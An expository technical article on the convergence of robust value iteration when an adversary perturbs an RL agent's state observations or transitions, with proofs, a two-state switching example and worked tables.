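# Convergence of robust value iteration under adversarial observation perturbations

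## What is value iteration, and what does an attack on observations change?

Value iteration is an algorithm for computing the best long-run behaviour in a decision problem whose rules are fully known. It starts from any table of numbers, one for each situation and available action, and repeats the same update until the table settles. The table settles because every update shrinks its error by at least a fixed factor. Richard Bellman laid the algorithm's foundations in the 1950s under the name dynamic programming, and much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, is still based on his update.

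This guarantee assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. A car with a faulty GPS receiver or a robot with a tampered camera feed may not. Robust value iteration aims to compute behaviour that still works well under the most damaging false observations. Whether its updates still converge depends on what the algorithm recomputes at each step, and this takes care to work out even for a problem with two states.

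### Markov decision processes

The usual model of a decision problem with many steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of then moving to state $s'$, and a discount factor $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

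A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The total discounted reward is then at most $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. They call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon because it indicates roughly how far ahead rewards still matter.

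A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ on observing $s$. Its value in state $s$ is the expected discounted total from there on,

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big].$$

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed to $a$ and all later actions drawn from $\pi$. Averaging $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's choice of $a$ gives $V^\pi(s)$. The Q-function is more useful than $V^\pi$ for choosing actions because it gives a separate value for each action in a state.

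In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls such a policy uniformly optimal and proves that no policy can beat it, even one that remembers the entire past. So there is a single optimal table, $Q^*$, and it doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Neither property is guaranteed once an adversary controls what the agent sees.

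### The Bellman operator and why it contracts

Value iteration computes $Q^*$ with the Bellman optimality operator $T$, which turns one table into another:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The operator $T$ sets each entry to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best entry for the next state in the current table. Applying $T$ once to all the entries is called a sweep. Value iteration starts from any table $Q_0$ and repeats the sweep, so $Q_k = TQ_{k-1}$. If $Q_0$ is all zeros, $Q_k$ holds the best discounted total the agent can collect in $k$ steps.

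The convergence proof measures the distance between two tables by their largest entrywise difference, the sup norm $\|Q_1-Q_2\|_\infty$. Call this distance $d$. In any next state $s'$, let $a^*$ be the best action according to $Q_1$. Since the largest entry of $Q_2$ in that state is at least $Q_2(s',a^*)$,

$$\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a') - \max_{a'}Q_2(s',a') \le Q_1(s',a^*) - Q_2(s',a^*) \le d.$$

Exchanging the two tables gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two maxima differ by at most $d$. Averaging over next states cannot push the difference above $d$. The reward appears in both updates and cancels, and the factor $\gamma$ remains:

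$$\|TQ_1 - TQ_2\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|Q_1-Q_2\|_\infty.$$

An operator with this property, for some factor below 1, is a contraction, and Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem of 1922 covers it. On a complete space (one with no missing limit points, such as the space of all tables of real numbers) a contraction has exactly one fixed point, a table that the operator leaves unchanged, and repeated application leads there from any start. For $T$ the fixed point is $Q^*$. The speed follows in one line. Because $TQ^* = Q^*$, each sweep multiplies the distance to $Q^*$ by at most $\gamma$, and after $k$ sweeps

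$$\|Q_k - Q^*\|_\infty \le \gamma^k\,\|Q_0-Q^*\|_\infty.$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the state-value version of this bound to Denardo (1967). Chen and colleagues point out that reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log(\|Q_0-Q^*\|_\infty/\varepsilon)$ sweeps. This limit depends on the size of the problem only through the initial error.

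Banach's theorem requires a single factor below 1 that bounds the shrinkage for every pair of points. The function $\sqrt{x^2+1}$ brings any two distinct real numbers closer together but has no fixed point, because the factor by which it shrinks their distance approaches 1 as the numbers grow. If an operator is not a contraction, its iterates may still converge, from some starting tables or from all of them, but the theorem can't be used to prove it.

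Nobody knows $Q^*$ in advance, so one needs a rule for when to stop. Grand-Clément gives one for the version of the algorithm that stores a single value per state. If another sweep would change no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, the current values are within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The greedy policy, which always takes the action that looks best under these values, then loses at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ relative to the optimal policy. At $\gamma=0.9$ this bound is $18\varepsilon$, so the policy's loss can be much larger than the error in the values.

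### An attacker between the state and the agent

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker to the MDP and named the result the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). The SA-MDP adds a perturbation set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, which contains the states the attacker may show the agent when the true state is $s$. One step runs as follows.

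1. The attacker sees the true state $s$ and shows the agent some $z = \nu(s)$ from $B(s)$.
2. The agent sees only $z$ and draws an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid z)$.
3. The reward is $r(s,a)$, and the next state follows $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. Both depend on the true state $s$; the shown state has no effect except through the action.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attack $\nu$ is a fixed function of the current state. This fits the attacks published at the time, which altered the current input of a network with fixed weights. They restrict $B(s)$ because an attacker without limits can make the problem trivial. They have in mind something like bounded sensor error, where the car is near a wall and its sensors place it a metre to the left of its true position.

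Although the attacker moves first within each step, the agent moves first in the game as a whole. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, describe the agent as a leader who commits to a policy and the attacker as a follower who studies that policy and picks the most harmful response. A policy's worst-case value is its value under that response.

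This is why older models of imperfect sensing do not fit. In a partially observable MDP, the agent also lacks the true state, but the observation probabilities are fixed. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) stress in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that in an SA-MDP these probabilities depend on the attacker's policy, which the attacker can adapt to the agent's. In robust MDPs, which predate SA-MDPs, an adversary chooses the transition probabilities while the agent sees the true state.

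Real attacks usually change raw inputs rather than state labels. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) studies an attacker who may alter each component of an observation by at most $\varepsilon$, and distinguishes this from the SA-MDP, where the attacker alters the state information itself. The two kinds of attack can still have the same effect. One attack in the paper pushes the agent's internal encoding of the scene towards that of a different state, so the planner works from the wrong state. The SA-MDP represents this outcome without modelling the pixels.

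### What may be shown, and what a display may hide

The attacker's question is which states it may show when the truth is $s$. The agent faces the opposite question: given the display $z$, which true states are possible? The answer is the preimage

$$B^{-1}(z) = \{s : z\in B(s)\}.$$

Suppose an obstacle detector can miss an obstacle but never reports one that isn't there. Then $B(\text{clear})$ contains only "clear", while $B(\text{obstacle})$ contains both readings. A reading of "obstacle" therefore means there is an obstacle, but a reading of "clear" is possible whether or not there is one. An agent would wrongly trust "clear" completely if it mistook $B(\text{clear})$, the set of readings a clear road can produce, for the set of states that can produce the reading "clear".

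In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used such preimages in a vision-based cruise control system, because at runtime the controller has only the observation, not the true state. They estimated the preimage from data and had the controller act on the riskiest state in it. In simulation, this kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios that had otherwise ended in a safety violation. They suspect the remaining failures occurred because the estimated preimages left out the true state.

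Much of the literature takes $B(s)$ to be a ball, the set of all states within distance $\varepsilon$ of $s$. Distance is symmetric, so $B^{-1}(z)$ is then the ball around $z$, and many papers write $B$ for both, although the two balls have different centres. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the attacker picks a display from the ball around the true state, and the agent rates each action by its worst Q-value over the ball around the display. Sun and Zheng note that the state a cautious agent prepares for can therefore be as far as $2\varepsilon$ from the true one.

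The agent can recover the true state from its observation only if it knows the attack and the attack never makes two states produce the same observation. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an inverse from observations to true states under these two conditions, but a worst-case attacker need not satisfy them.

### The switching example

A problem with two states can show most of what can go wrong. The switching example has states $s_1$ and $s_2$ and actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. Action $a_1$ always leads to $s_1$, and action $a_2$ always leads to $s_2$. The reward is 1 if the state changes and 0 if it stays the same. In either state, the attacker can show the agent $s_1$ or $s_2$, so $B(s_1)=B(s_2)=\{s_1,s_2\}$. These perturbation sets are as large as possible, which is harsher than bounded sensor error but keeps the calculations short.

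Without an attack, the best policy takes $a_2$ in $s_1$ and $a_1$ in $s_2$, and collects 1 at every step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this earns $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ from either state. Value iteration from a table of zeros finds the same answer. By symmetry, each table has only two distinct entries, one for switching states and one for staying. The entry for staying is 0.9 times the largest entry in the previous table, and the entry for switching is 1 more than that.

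| Sweep $k$ | Switch | Stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 5.51 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 8.95 |
| limit | 10 | 9 |

After $k$ sweeps, the value of each state is the larger entry, $10(1-0.9^k)$. The initial error is 10 and the error after $k$ sweeps is exactly $10\cdot 0.9^k$, so the general bound holds with equality in this example. Getting within 0.1 of the optimum takes 44 sweeps.

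If the attacker swaps the labels, the agent in $s_1$ sees $s_2$ and takes $a_1$, which leaves it in $s_1$ with no reward. The same happens in $s_2$. The policy that earned 10 now earns nothing, although the transitions and rewards haven't changed. The Q-values still correctly describe the unattacked problem, but the agent can no longer use them, because the maximum in the Bellman operator picks an action separately for each true state, while the agent can only pick one for each observed state.

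### Policy and attack: what stays fixed

"Value iteration under attack" can refer to three different computations, and a convergence result for one of them need not hold for another.

Suppose first that the policy $\pi$ and the attack $\nu$ are both fixed. An agent that follows $\pi$ on displays produced by $\nu$ takes action $a$ in true state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$. That is an ordinary policy on true states, as Zhang and colleagues observe, and its value satisfies the ordinary equation

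$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid\nu(s))\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big].$$

With the labels swapped in the switching example, the merged policy is "stay where you are", and its value is 0. Ordinary MDP theory fully covers this case.

To find out how badly a finished policy could do, an engineer can keep the policy fixed and solve for the worst attack. For every true state $s$, each sweep uses the observation in $B(s)$ that leaves the agent worst off. The update therefore takes a minimum over observations where ordinary value iteration takes a maximum over actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that this update is still a contraction.

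Designing a robust policy is harder because neither the policy nor the attack is given in advance. Sun and Zheng follow a natural procedure that derives both from the current table. It chooses a policy that looks good against attack, finds the attacker's reply, updates the table with the resulting actions, and repeats. A small change in the table can now change the policy, the attacker's reply, or both. The proof for the ordinary operator compared two maxima over the same actions in the same true state, and it does not apply to this procedure without changes. The convergence result for this procedure differs from the one for a fixed policy.

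## Does the worst-case evaluation of a fixed policy converge?

The worst-case evaluation of a fixed policy converges for every discount factor below 1. Zhang and colleagues prove this in Theorem 2 of their paper by slightly modifying the argument for ordinary value iteration.

### The operator and its contraction

The evaluation stores one number per true state. One sweep applies the operator

$$(L_\pi V)(s) = \min_{z\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid z)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big]$$

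to every state $s$. It goes through the displays that the attacker may show in $s$, works out how well the agent would do on seeing each one, and keeps the lowest result.

To prove contraction, take two tables $V_1$ and $V_2$ whose largest entrywise difference is $d$, and look at a single state $s$. Write $f_1(z)$ for the expression after the minimum when the table is $V_1$, and $f_2(z)$ when it is $V_2$. At any one display, both expressions contain the same action probabilities and the same rewards. The rewards cancel:

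$$f_1(z)-f_2(z) = \gamma\sum_a \pi(a\mid z)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[V_1(s')-V_2(s')\big] \le \gamma d.$$

The two minima may lie at different displays, so this comparison doesn't apply to them directly. Let $z_2$ be the display that minimizes $f_2$. The minimum of $f_1$ is at most $f_1(z_2)$, and therefore

$$\min_z f_1(z) - \min_z f_2(z) \le f_1(z_2) - f_2(z_2) \le \gamma d.$$

Exchanging the tables gives the same bound in the other direction. Since this holds in every state,

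$$\|L_\pi V_1 - L_\pi V_2\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|V_1-V_2\|_\infty.$$

By Banach's theorem, the sweeps converge from any starting table to a single fixed point $V^*$.

$V^*$ is the worst-case value of $\pi$. For any fixed attack $\nu$, repeated evaluation sweeps starting from $V^*$ converge to the value of $\pi$ under $\nu$. The first sweep cannot lower any entry, because $V^*$ already uses the minimum over all displays. Later sweeps cannot either, because higher next-state values cannot lower the result. The value of $\pi$ under $\nu$ is therefore at least $V^*$ in every state. The attack that always shows the minimizing display attains $V^*$ exactly.

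The proof uses the fixed policy in one place, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ share the same action probabilities. If the policy depended on the table, a small difference between the tables could produce a large difference between $f_1$ and $f_2$ at the same display.

Later work has reused the argument under the same condition. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to radio links that must avoid jamming. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) softens the operator by mixing the worst-case value with the value under a fixed distribution of perturbations. Both parts contract by $\gamma$, so the mixture does too. That proof follows an earlier one for WocaR, which trains a neural network to estimate worst-case values.

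### The attacker's own decision problem

There is a simple reason why evaluation behaves so well. Once the policy is fixed, the agent is just another part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary MDP:

- Its states are the true states, which the attacker sees.
- Its actions in state $s$ are the displays in $B(s)$.
- Showing $z$ earns the attacker $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid z)\,r(s,a)$, the agent's expected reward with the sign reversed.
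- The next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a\pi(a\mid z)P(s'\mid s,a)$.

Zhang and colleagues let the attacker show the policy any state, whatever the true state $s$ is, but penalize the attacker heavily for showing one outside $B(s)$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, any penalty above 10 is enough to deter this, because an attacker who shows only permitted states never loses more than 10 in total.

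The known results for ordinary MDPs now apply to the attacker's problem. A worst attack exists, and the same attack is worst from every starting state. It can also be deterministic and depend only on the current state. An attacker who randomizes or remembers the past can therefore do no more damage to a memoryless policy, so Zhang and colleagues can assume a deterministic, memoryless attacker when evaluating one.

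McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the construction to an attacker who can also change the true state, the agent's action and the reward. They split each time step into four parts and include in the attacker's state what has happened so far within the step. Because the attacker collects a reward only once every four parts, they use the discount factor $\gamma^{1/4}$, about 0.974 when $\gamma=0.9$. They prove that any optimal deterministic, stationary policy for this larger MDP is an optimal attack.

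If rewards take finitely many values, the larger MDP is only polynomially bigger than the original problem, so standard planning methods find the worst attack in polynomial time. An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the agent's policy can learn the attack by ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also works for aims other than damage, such as making the agent imitate a target policy as often as possible. The defender's problem of choosing a good policy is NP-hard in general.

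The same method works when the adversary attacks transitions. Grand-Clément evaluates a fixed policy in a robust MDP by treating the adversary's choice of transition probabilities in each state as an action in an "adversarial MDP".

### Evaluating a policy in the switching example

The best policy without an attack takes $a_2$ on seeing $s_1$ and $a_1$ on seeing $s_2$. Suppose the current table has the same entry $v$ for both states. When the true state is $s_1$, the attacker can show $s_1$, which makes the agent switch and is worth $1+\gamma v$, or show $s_2$, which makes the agent stay and is worth $\gamma v$. The minimum is $\gamma v$, and by symmetry the result is the same in $s_2$.

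Each sweep therefore multiplies the estimate by $\gamma$. If the estimate starts at $1/(1-\gamma)$, the policy's value without an attack, it equals $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ after $k$ sweeps and converges to 0, the policy's true worst-case value.

| Sweeps | Estimate at $\gamma=0.9$ | Estimate at $\gamma=0.99$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 90.4 |
| 44 | 0.097 | 64.3 |
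| 100 | 0.0003 | 36.6 |
| 688 | below $10^{-30}$ | 0.099 |

The estimate first falls below 0.1 after 44 sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$ and after 688 at $\gamma=0.99$. The effective horizon is ten times longer at $\gamma=0.99$, but the number of sweeps is almost sixteen times larger because the starting error is also ten times larger.

The starting table affects how the estimates converge. From a table of zeros, the estimate is correct immediately, because showing the wrong label gives 0 and the table never changes. More generally, when no reward is negative, sweeps from zero never lower the estimates, which approach the worst-case value from below. Stopping early therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's expected return under any permitted attack. When rewards are between 0 and 1, estimates that start at $1/(1-\gamma)$ approach the worst-case value from above. After $k$ sweeps from each starting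 table, the worst-case value lies between the two estimates, which differ by at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$.

### When to stop

The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues give starts from zeros and stops when the largest change in a sweep, $\Delta$, falls below a threshold $\varepsilon$. As in ordinary value iteration, this does not mean that the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. If $V_k$ is the table after the last sweep, contraction gives

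$$\|V_k-V^*\|_\infty \le \gamma\|V_{k-1}-V^*\|_\infty \le \gamma\big(\Delta+\|V_k-V^*\|_\infty\big),$$

and solving for the error yields

$$\|V_k-V^*\|_\infty\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Delta.$$

The error can be 9 times the last change at $\gamma=0.9$ and 99 times at $\gamma=0.99$. Iterating until the last change is at most $\eta(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ guarantees an error of at most $\eta$.

The switching example exactly reaches this limit when the iteration starts from a value of 10. At $\gamma=0.9$, the change drops below 0.1 at sweep 23. Stopping there would give a worst-case value of 0.89, although the true value is 0. The corrected threshold for an error of 0.1 is 0.011, and the change drops below it at sweep 44.

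### Random noise

Sensor errors often have no attacker behind them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, let a noise source show $z$ with probability $N(z\mid s)$ when the true state is $s$. Averaging over the noise gives an ordinary policy on true states,

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\sum_z N(z\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid z),$$

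and its evaluation contracts by $\gamma$ like that of any other policy.

They also study distributional reinforcement learning, which tracks the whole probability distribution of the discounted total instead of its mean. They measure the distance between two distributions with the Wasserstein metric, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. The update is again a contraction under random noise.

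They state the same result for an attacker who minimizes the mean, but their proof assumes that one of the two distributions lies above the other throughout. Without this assumption the result fails. Suppose one display leads to a certain return close to 0, and another leads to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The attacker chooses the gamble if the certain return is $+0.01$, but not if it is $-0.01$. A change of 0.02 in the table then moves the updated distribution by a distance of $\gamma$. The means still converge by Theorem 2.

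### Safety costs

In many applications a policy must also keep some cost, such as the cost of collisions, below a limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study an attacker who maximizes the expected discounted cost. If this worst-case cost is within the limit, the policy is safe against every permitted attack. The evaluation operator takes a maximum over displays where Zhang and colleagues take a minimum, and contraction follows as before from the inequality for two maxima. The contraction theorem in the main text covers only one fixed attack; the result for the worst attack is in an appendix.

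They also prove contraction for an attacker who maximizes the agent's reward. In the problems they study, any policy that earns more than the best safe one must break the safety limit, so this attacker can make the agent unsafe without an obvious drop in performance. In one simulated task, a car had to drive fast without leaving a track or exceeding a speed limit. Its average cost was 0.16 without an attack and about 184 under either kind of attack, while its reward rose from 561 to about 625.

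These attacks relied on learned value estimates and a gradient search over perturbed observations, so the measured costs are only lower bounds on the worst-case cost. In another task, a four-legged robot incurred a cost of 66 under the attack meant to maximize cost and 121 under the one meant to maximize reward. An exact maximum-cost attack should produce at least as high a cost as the other attack, which suggests that the approximate search missed the worst case.

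### Policies with memory

If the agent remembers past observations, its reaction to a displayed observation depends on its memory, so the attacker's MDP must track that memory as well as the true state. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies with finitely many memory states. Its adversary may change the probability of each observation by at most a set amount.

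How long evaluation takes depends on whether the adversary may use different distortions at different points in the agent's history. If it may, it can choose separately for each combination of true state and memory state, and evaluation takes polynomial time. If it must commit to one distortion for each state and action, the choices are no longer independent, and the exact method can take exponential time.

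The paper illustrates the difference with a rover that checks the size and texture of sand before entering a corridor. The sand is passable if it is large and smooth or small and angular. Suppose it is large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. If the rover has measured the size correctly, the adversary wants it to read the texture as smooth. If it has mismeasured the size as small, the adversary wants it to read the texture as angular. An adversary with only one distortion for this kind of sand cannot do both.

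Allowing different distortions can only lower the worst-case value, so any error in the fast calculation is an underestimate. Kraske and colleagues use this calculation to find how much distortion a finished policy can tolerate. A larger permitted distortion never raises the worst-case value, so they can find the limit by repeatedly halving an interval.

### How much value can an attack destroy?

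The evaluation needs the transition probabilities and rewards. Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues instead gives a bound that uses little more than the policy itself. It measures how much a false display can change the agent's behaviour by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. The distance is 0 if the agent acts the same way on both displays and 1 if it never takes the same action. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance between $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot\mid z)$ over all true states $s$ and permitted displays $z$. The theorem states that the attack lowers the value of any state by at most $\alpha\delta$, with

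$$\alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R,$$

where $R$ is the largest absolute reward. The proof merges the policy and the worst attack into one ordinary policy. This merged policy differs from $\pi$ by at most $\delta$ in every state. A general bound on the difference in value between two policies, from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, then gives the result.

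At $\gamma=0.9$ the fraction is 90, so $\alpha=182R$. All values lie between $-10R$ and $10R$, so no attack can lower a value by more than $20R$. The bound is therefore uninformative once $\delta$ exceeds $20/182$, or about 0.11.

The published constant is also slightly too small. The bound of Achiam and colleagues has two terms, and Zhang and colleagues omit a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one of them. Restoring it gives

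$$\alpha=\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is $200R$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

An example shows that the correction is needed. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a good state, and a false observation makes it take a bad action with probability 0.001. The bad action gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state where the reward is −1 per step forever. At $\gamma=0.9$ the attack lowers the value by 0.198, which exceeds the published bound of 0.182 but not the corrected bound of 0.2. The corrected bound is uninformative once $\delta$ reaches $1-\gamma$, which is 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$.

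The square appears because an attack can mislead the agent at every step, and a single wrong action can reduce all later rewards. In the switching example, a wrong action loses only one reward, since both states have the same expected future rewards afterwards. If a policy chooses the switching action for the displayed state with probability $p\ge 1/2$, and the other action otherwise, then $\delta=2p-1$. The worst attack swaps the labels, so the agent switches with probability $1-p$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the values are as follows.

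| $p$ | $\delta$ | Value without attack | Worst-case value | Actual loss | Corrected bound on the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is twenty times the actual loss in every row where the loss isn't zero. It has mainly been used to justify penalizing large values of $\delta$ during training.

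A policy that loses little under attack can still be poor. An agent that always takes $a_1$ ignores the display, so $\delta=0$ and an attack doesn't lower its value. But that value is only 0 from $s_1$ and 1 from $s_2$, while the agent that picks an action at random gets 5 from either state.

Theorem 2 gives the correct worst-case value for each of these policies, but no method for finding a better one. Evaluating every candidate is impossible because there are infinitely many ways to randomize.

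## Why does robust value iteration converge when transitions, not observations, are attacked?

In most of the literature, "robust value iteration" means an algorithm for robust MDPs, where an adversary picks the transition probabilities and the agent always sees the true state. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, and the modern theory goes back to Iyengar (2005), Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). Their algorithm picks a new policy at every sweep and still converges for every discount factor below 1. This guarantee does not cover false observations, because an agent that cannot see the true state cannot choose its action separately for each state.

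### The max-min update

An uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ contains all the transition probabilities that the adversary may choose. The agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then picks the $P$ in $\mathcal{P}$ that hurts it most. One sweep of robust value iteration applies

$$(TV)(s) = \max_{x}\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\,\sum_a x(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

to every state $s$. Here $x$ ranges over the probability distributions on actions, and the reward may depend on the state that the agent reaches.

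To prove contraction, take two tables $V_1$ and $V_2$ whose largest entrywise difference is $d$, and fix a state $s$, a distribution $x$ and a choice $P$. The expression after the minimum then contains the same rewards and probabilities for both tables, so its value under $V_1$ exceeds its value under $V_2$ by at most $\gamma d$. This holds for every $P$, so it still holds after minimizing over $P$. It also holds for every $x$, so it survives the maximum as well:

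$$(TV_1)(s)\le (TV_2)(s)+\gamma d.$$

Exchanging the tables gives the other direction, and $T$ contracts by $\gamma$.

The proof holds even if the two tables lead to different actions in $s$. Any action $x$ that the agent prefers under $V_1$ is also available under $V_2$, where it is worth almost as much. The best achievable payoff in $s$ therefore changes little between the tables.

Grand-Clément points out that this proof requires only that $\mathcal{P}$ be compact, which ensures that the minima exist. The structure of $\mathcal{P}$ does matter for whether the fixed point is the value of any policy.

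### What rectangularity adds

The operator solves a separate minimization in each state, but the adversary has to settle on a single $P$ for the whole problem. If the worst $P$ for one state conflicts with the worst $P$ for another, the fixed point describes an adversary stronger than the real one. Rectangularity rules out such conflicts, and it comes in two forms:

- In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the transitions out of each state without restricting its choice in other states. Formally, $\mathcal{P}$ is a product of one set per state.
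- In an sa-rectangular set, it also chooses separately for each action, so $\mathcal{P}$ is a product of one set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ per state and action.

The difference can also be understood in terms of timing. Suppose the adversary may choose again at every step. If it sees both the state and the agent's action before choosing, it is as powerful against a memoryless policy as an sa-rectangular adversary. If it sees only the state, it is as powerful as an s-rectangular one.

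With s-rectangularity, the fixed point $V^*$ of $T$ yields a best memoryless policy. Choosing a distribution $x$ in each state that attains the maximum for $V^*$ gives a policy $\pi^*$, since the agent's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another. The evaluation operator of $\pi^*$ leaves $V^*$ unchanged, so $V^*$ is the worst-case value of $\pi^*$. For any other memoryless policy $\pi$ with worst-case value $V^\pi$, applying $T$ to $V^\pi$ cannot lower it in any state, because $T$ maximizes over all the agent's distributions, including the one $\pi$ uses. Further sweeps never lower the values and converge to $V^*$, so $V^\pi\le V^*$ in every state.

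A policy with memory could still do better if $\mathcal{P}$ is not convex, meaning that the adversary cannot choose mixtures. Grand-Clément gives an example that amounts to repeatedly choosing between two doors. One door leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, after which the agent returns to the doors. The adversary decides once which door is good. At $\gamma=0.9$, the best memoryless policy tosses a coin every time and earns 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin once, remembers the result and uses the good door from then on earns 4.29. If the adversary may also choose mixtures, it can make each door lead to the good state half the time, so the agent has nothing to learn and can earn at most 2.37.

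For convex, compact, s-rectangular sets of transition probabilities, memory never helps the agent. By a minimax argument, the set contains transition probabilities $P^*$ for which $\pi^*$ is optimal in the ordinary MDP, where no policy with memory beats the best memoryless one. But the agent may have to randomize. In one two-state example with $\gamma=1/2$, the optimal policy picks an action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73.

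Sa-rectangular sets don't even need convexity. A deterministic policy is optimal, and the update simplifies to a comparison of one number per action:

$$(TV)(s)=\max_a\,\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\,\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The stopping rule of ordinary value iteration and its bound on the greedy policy's loss carry over with the same constants.

### A switch that can fail

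In a variant of the switching example, the agent sees the true state, but the adversary can make a switch fail with any probability $p$ up to 0.1. After a failed switch, the agent stays where it is and gets no reward. The adversary picks $p$ separately for each state, so the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular.

If both states have value $v$, switching is worth

$$\min_{0\le p\le 0.1}\big[(1-p)(1+\gamma v)+p\gamma v\big]=0.9+\gamma v,$$

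and staying is worth $\gamma v$. The agent switches, and the fixed point is $0.9/(1-\gamma)$, or 9 at $\gamma=0.9$. A 10% failure rate costs 10% of the value. By comparison, an attacker who swaps the labels reduces the value of the same policy from 10 to 0.

Starting from a lopsided table shows the contraction at work while both sides change their minds. The table below uses $\gamma=0.9$.

| Sweep | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ | Largest error | Agent's choice in $s_1$ | Adversary's $p$ for a switch from $s_1$ |
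| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 11 | | |
| 1 | 18 | 17.1 | 9 | stay | 0 |
| 2 | 16.37 | 17.02 | 8.02 | switch | 0.1 |
| 3 | 16.16 | 15.69 | 7.16 | switch | 0.1 |

In the first sweep, $s_1$ looks so much better than $s_2$ that the agent stays in $s_1$, and the adversary would let a switch succeed. In the second sweep, the agent tries to switch and the adversary blocks it. Each sweep still multiplies the error by at most 0.9.

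Now suppose that the two failure probabilities can add up to at most 0.1. The adversary's choice in one state then restricts its choice in the other, so the set is no longer rectangular. The update handles each state separately and ignores the shared limit, so it still uses a failure probability of 0.1 in both states and converges to 9. The best policy is still to switch every time, but its true worst-case value is 9.45 from either state. The adversary achieves this by assigning the full 0.1 to the state where the agent starts, so no single attack is worst from both states.

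These defects are general. Grand-Clément proves that for a compact, convex set, the fixed point of $T$ gives the right value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. Among such sets, when there are at least two states and two actions, only s-rectangular ones guarantee that for any rewards and discount factor, a single policy is best from every starting distribution.

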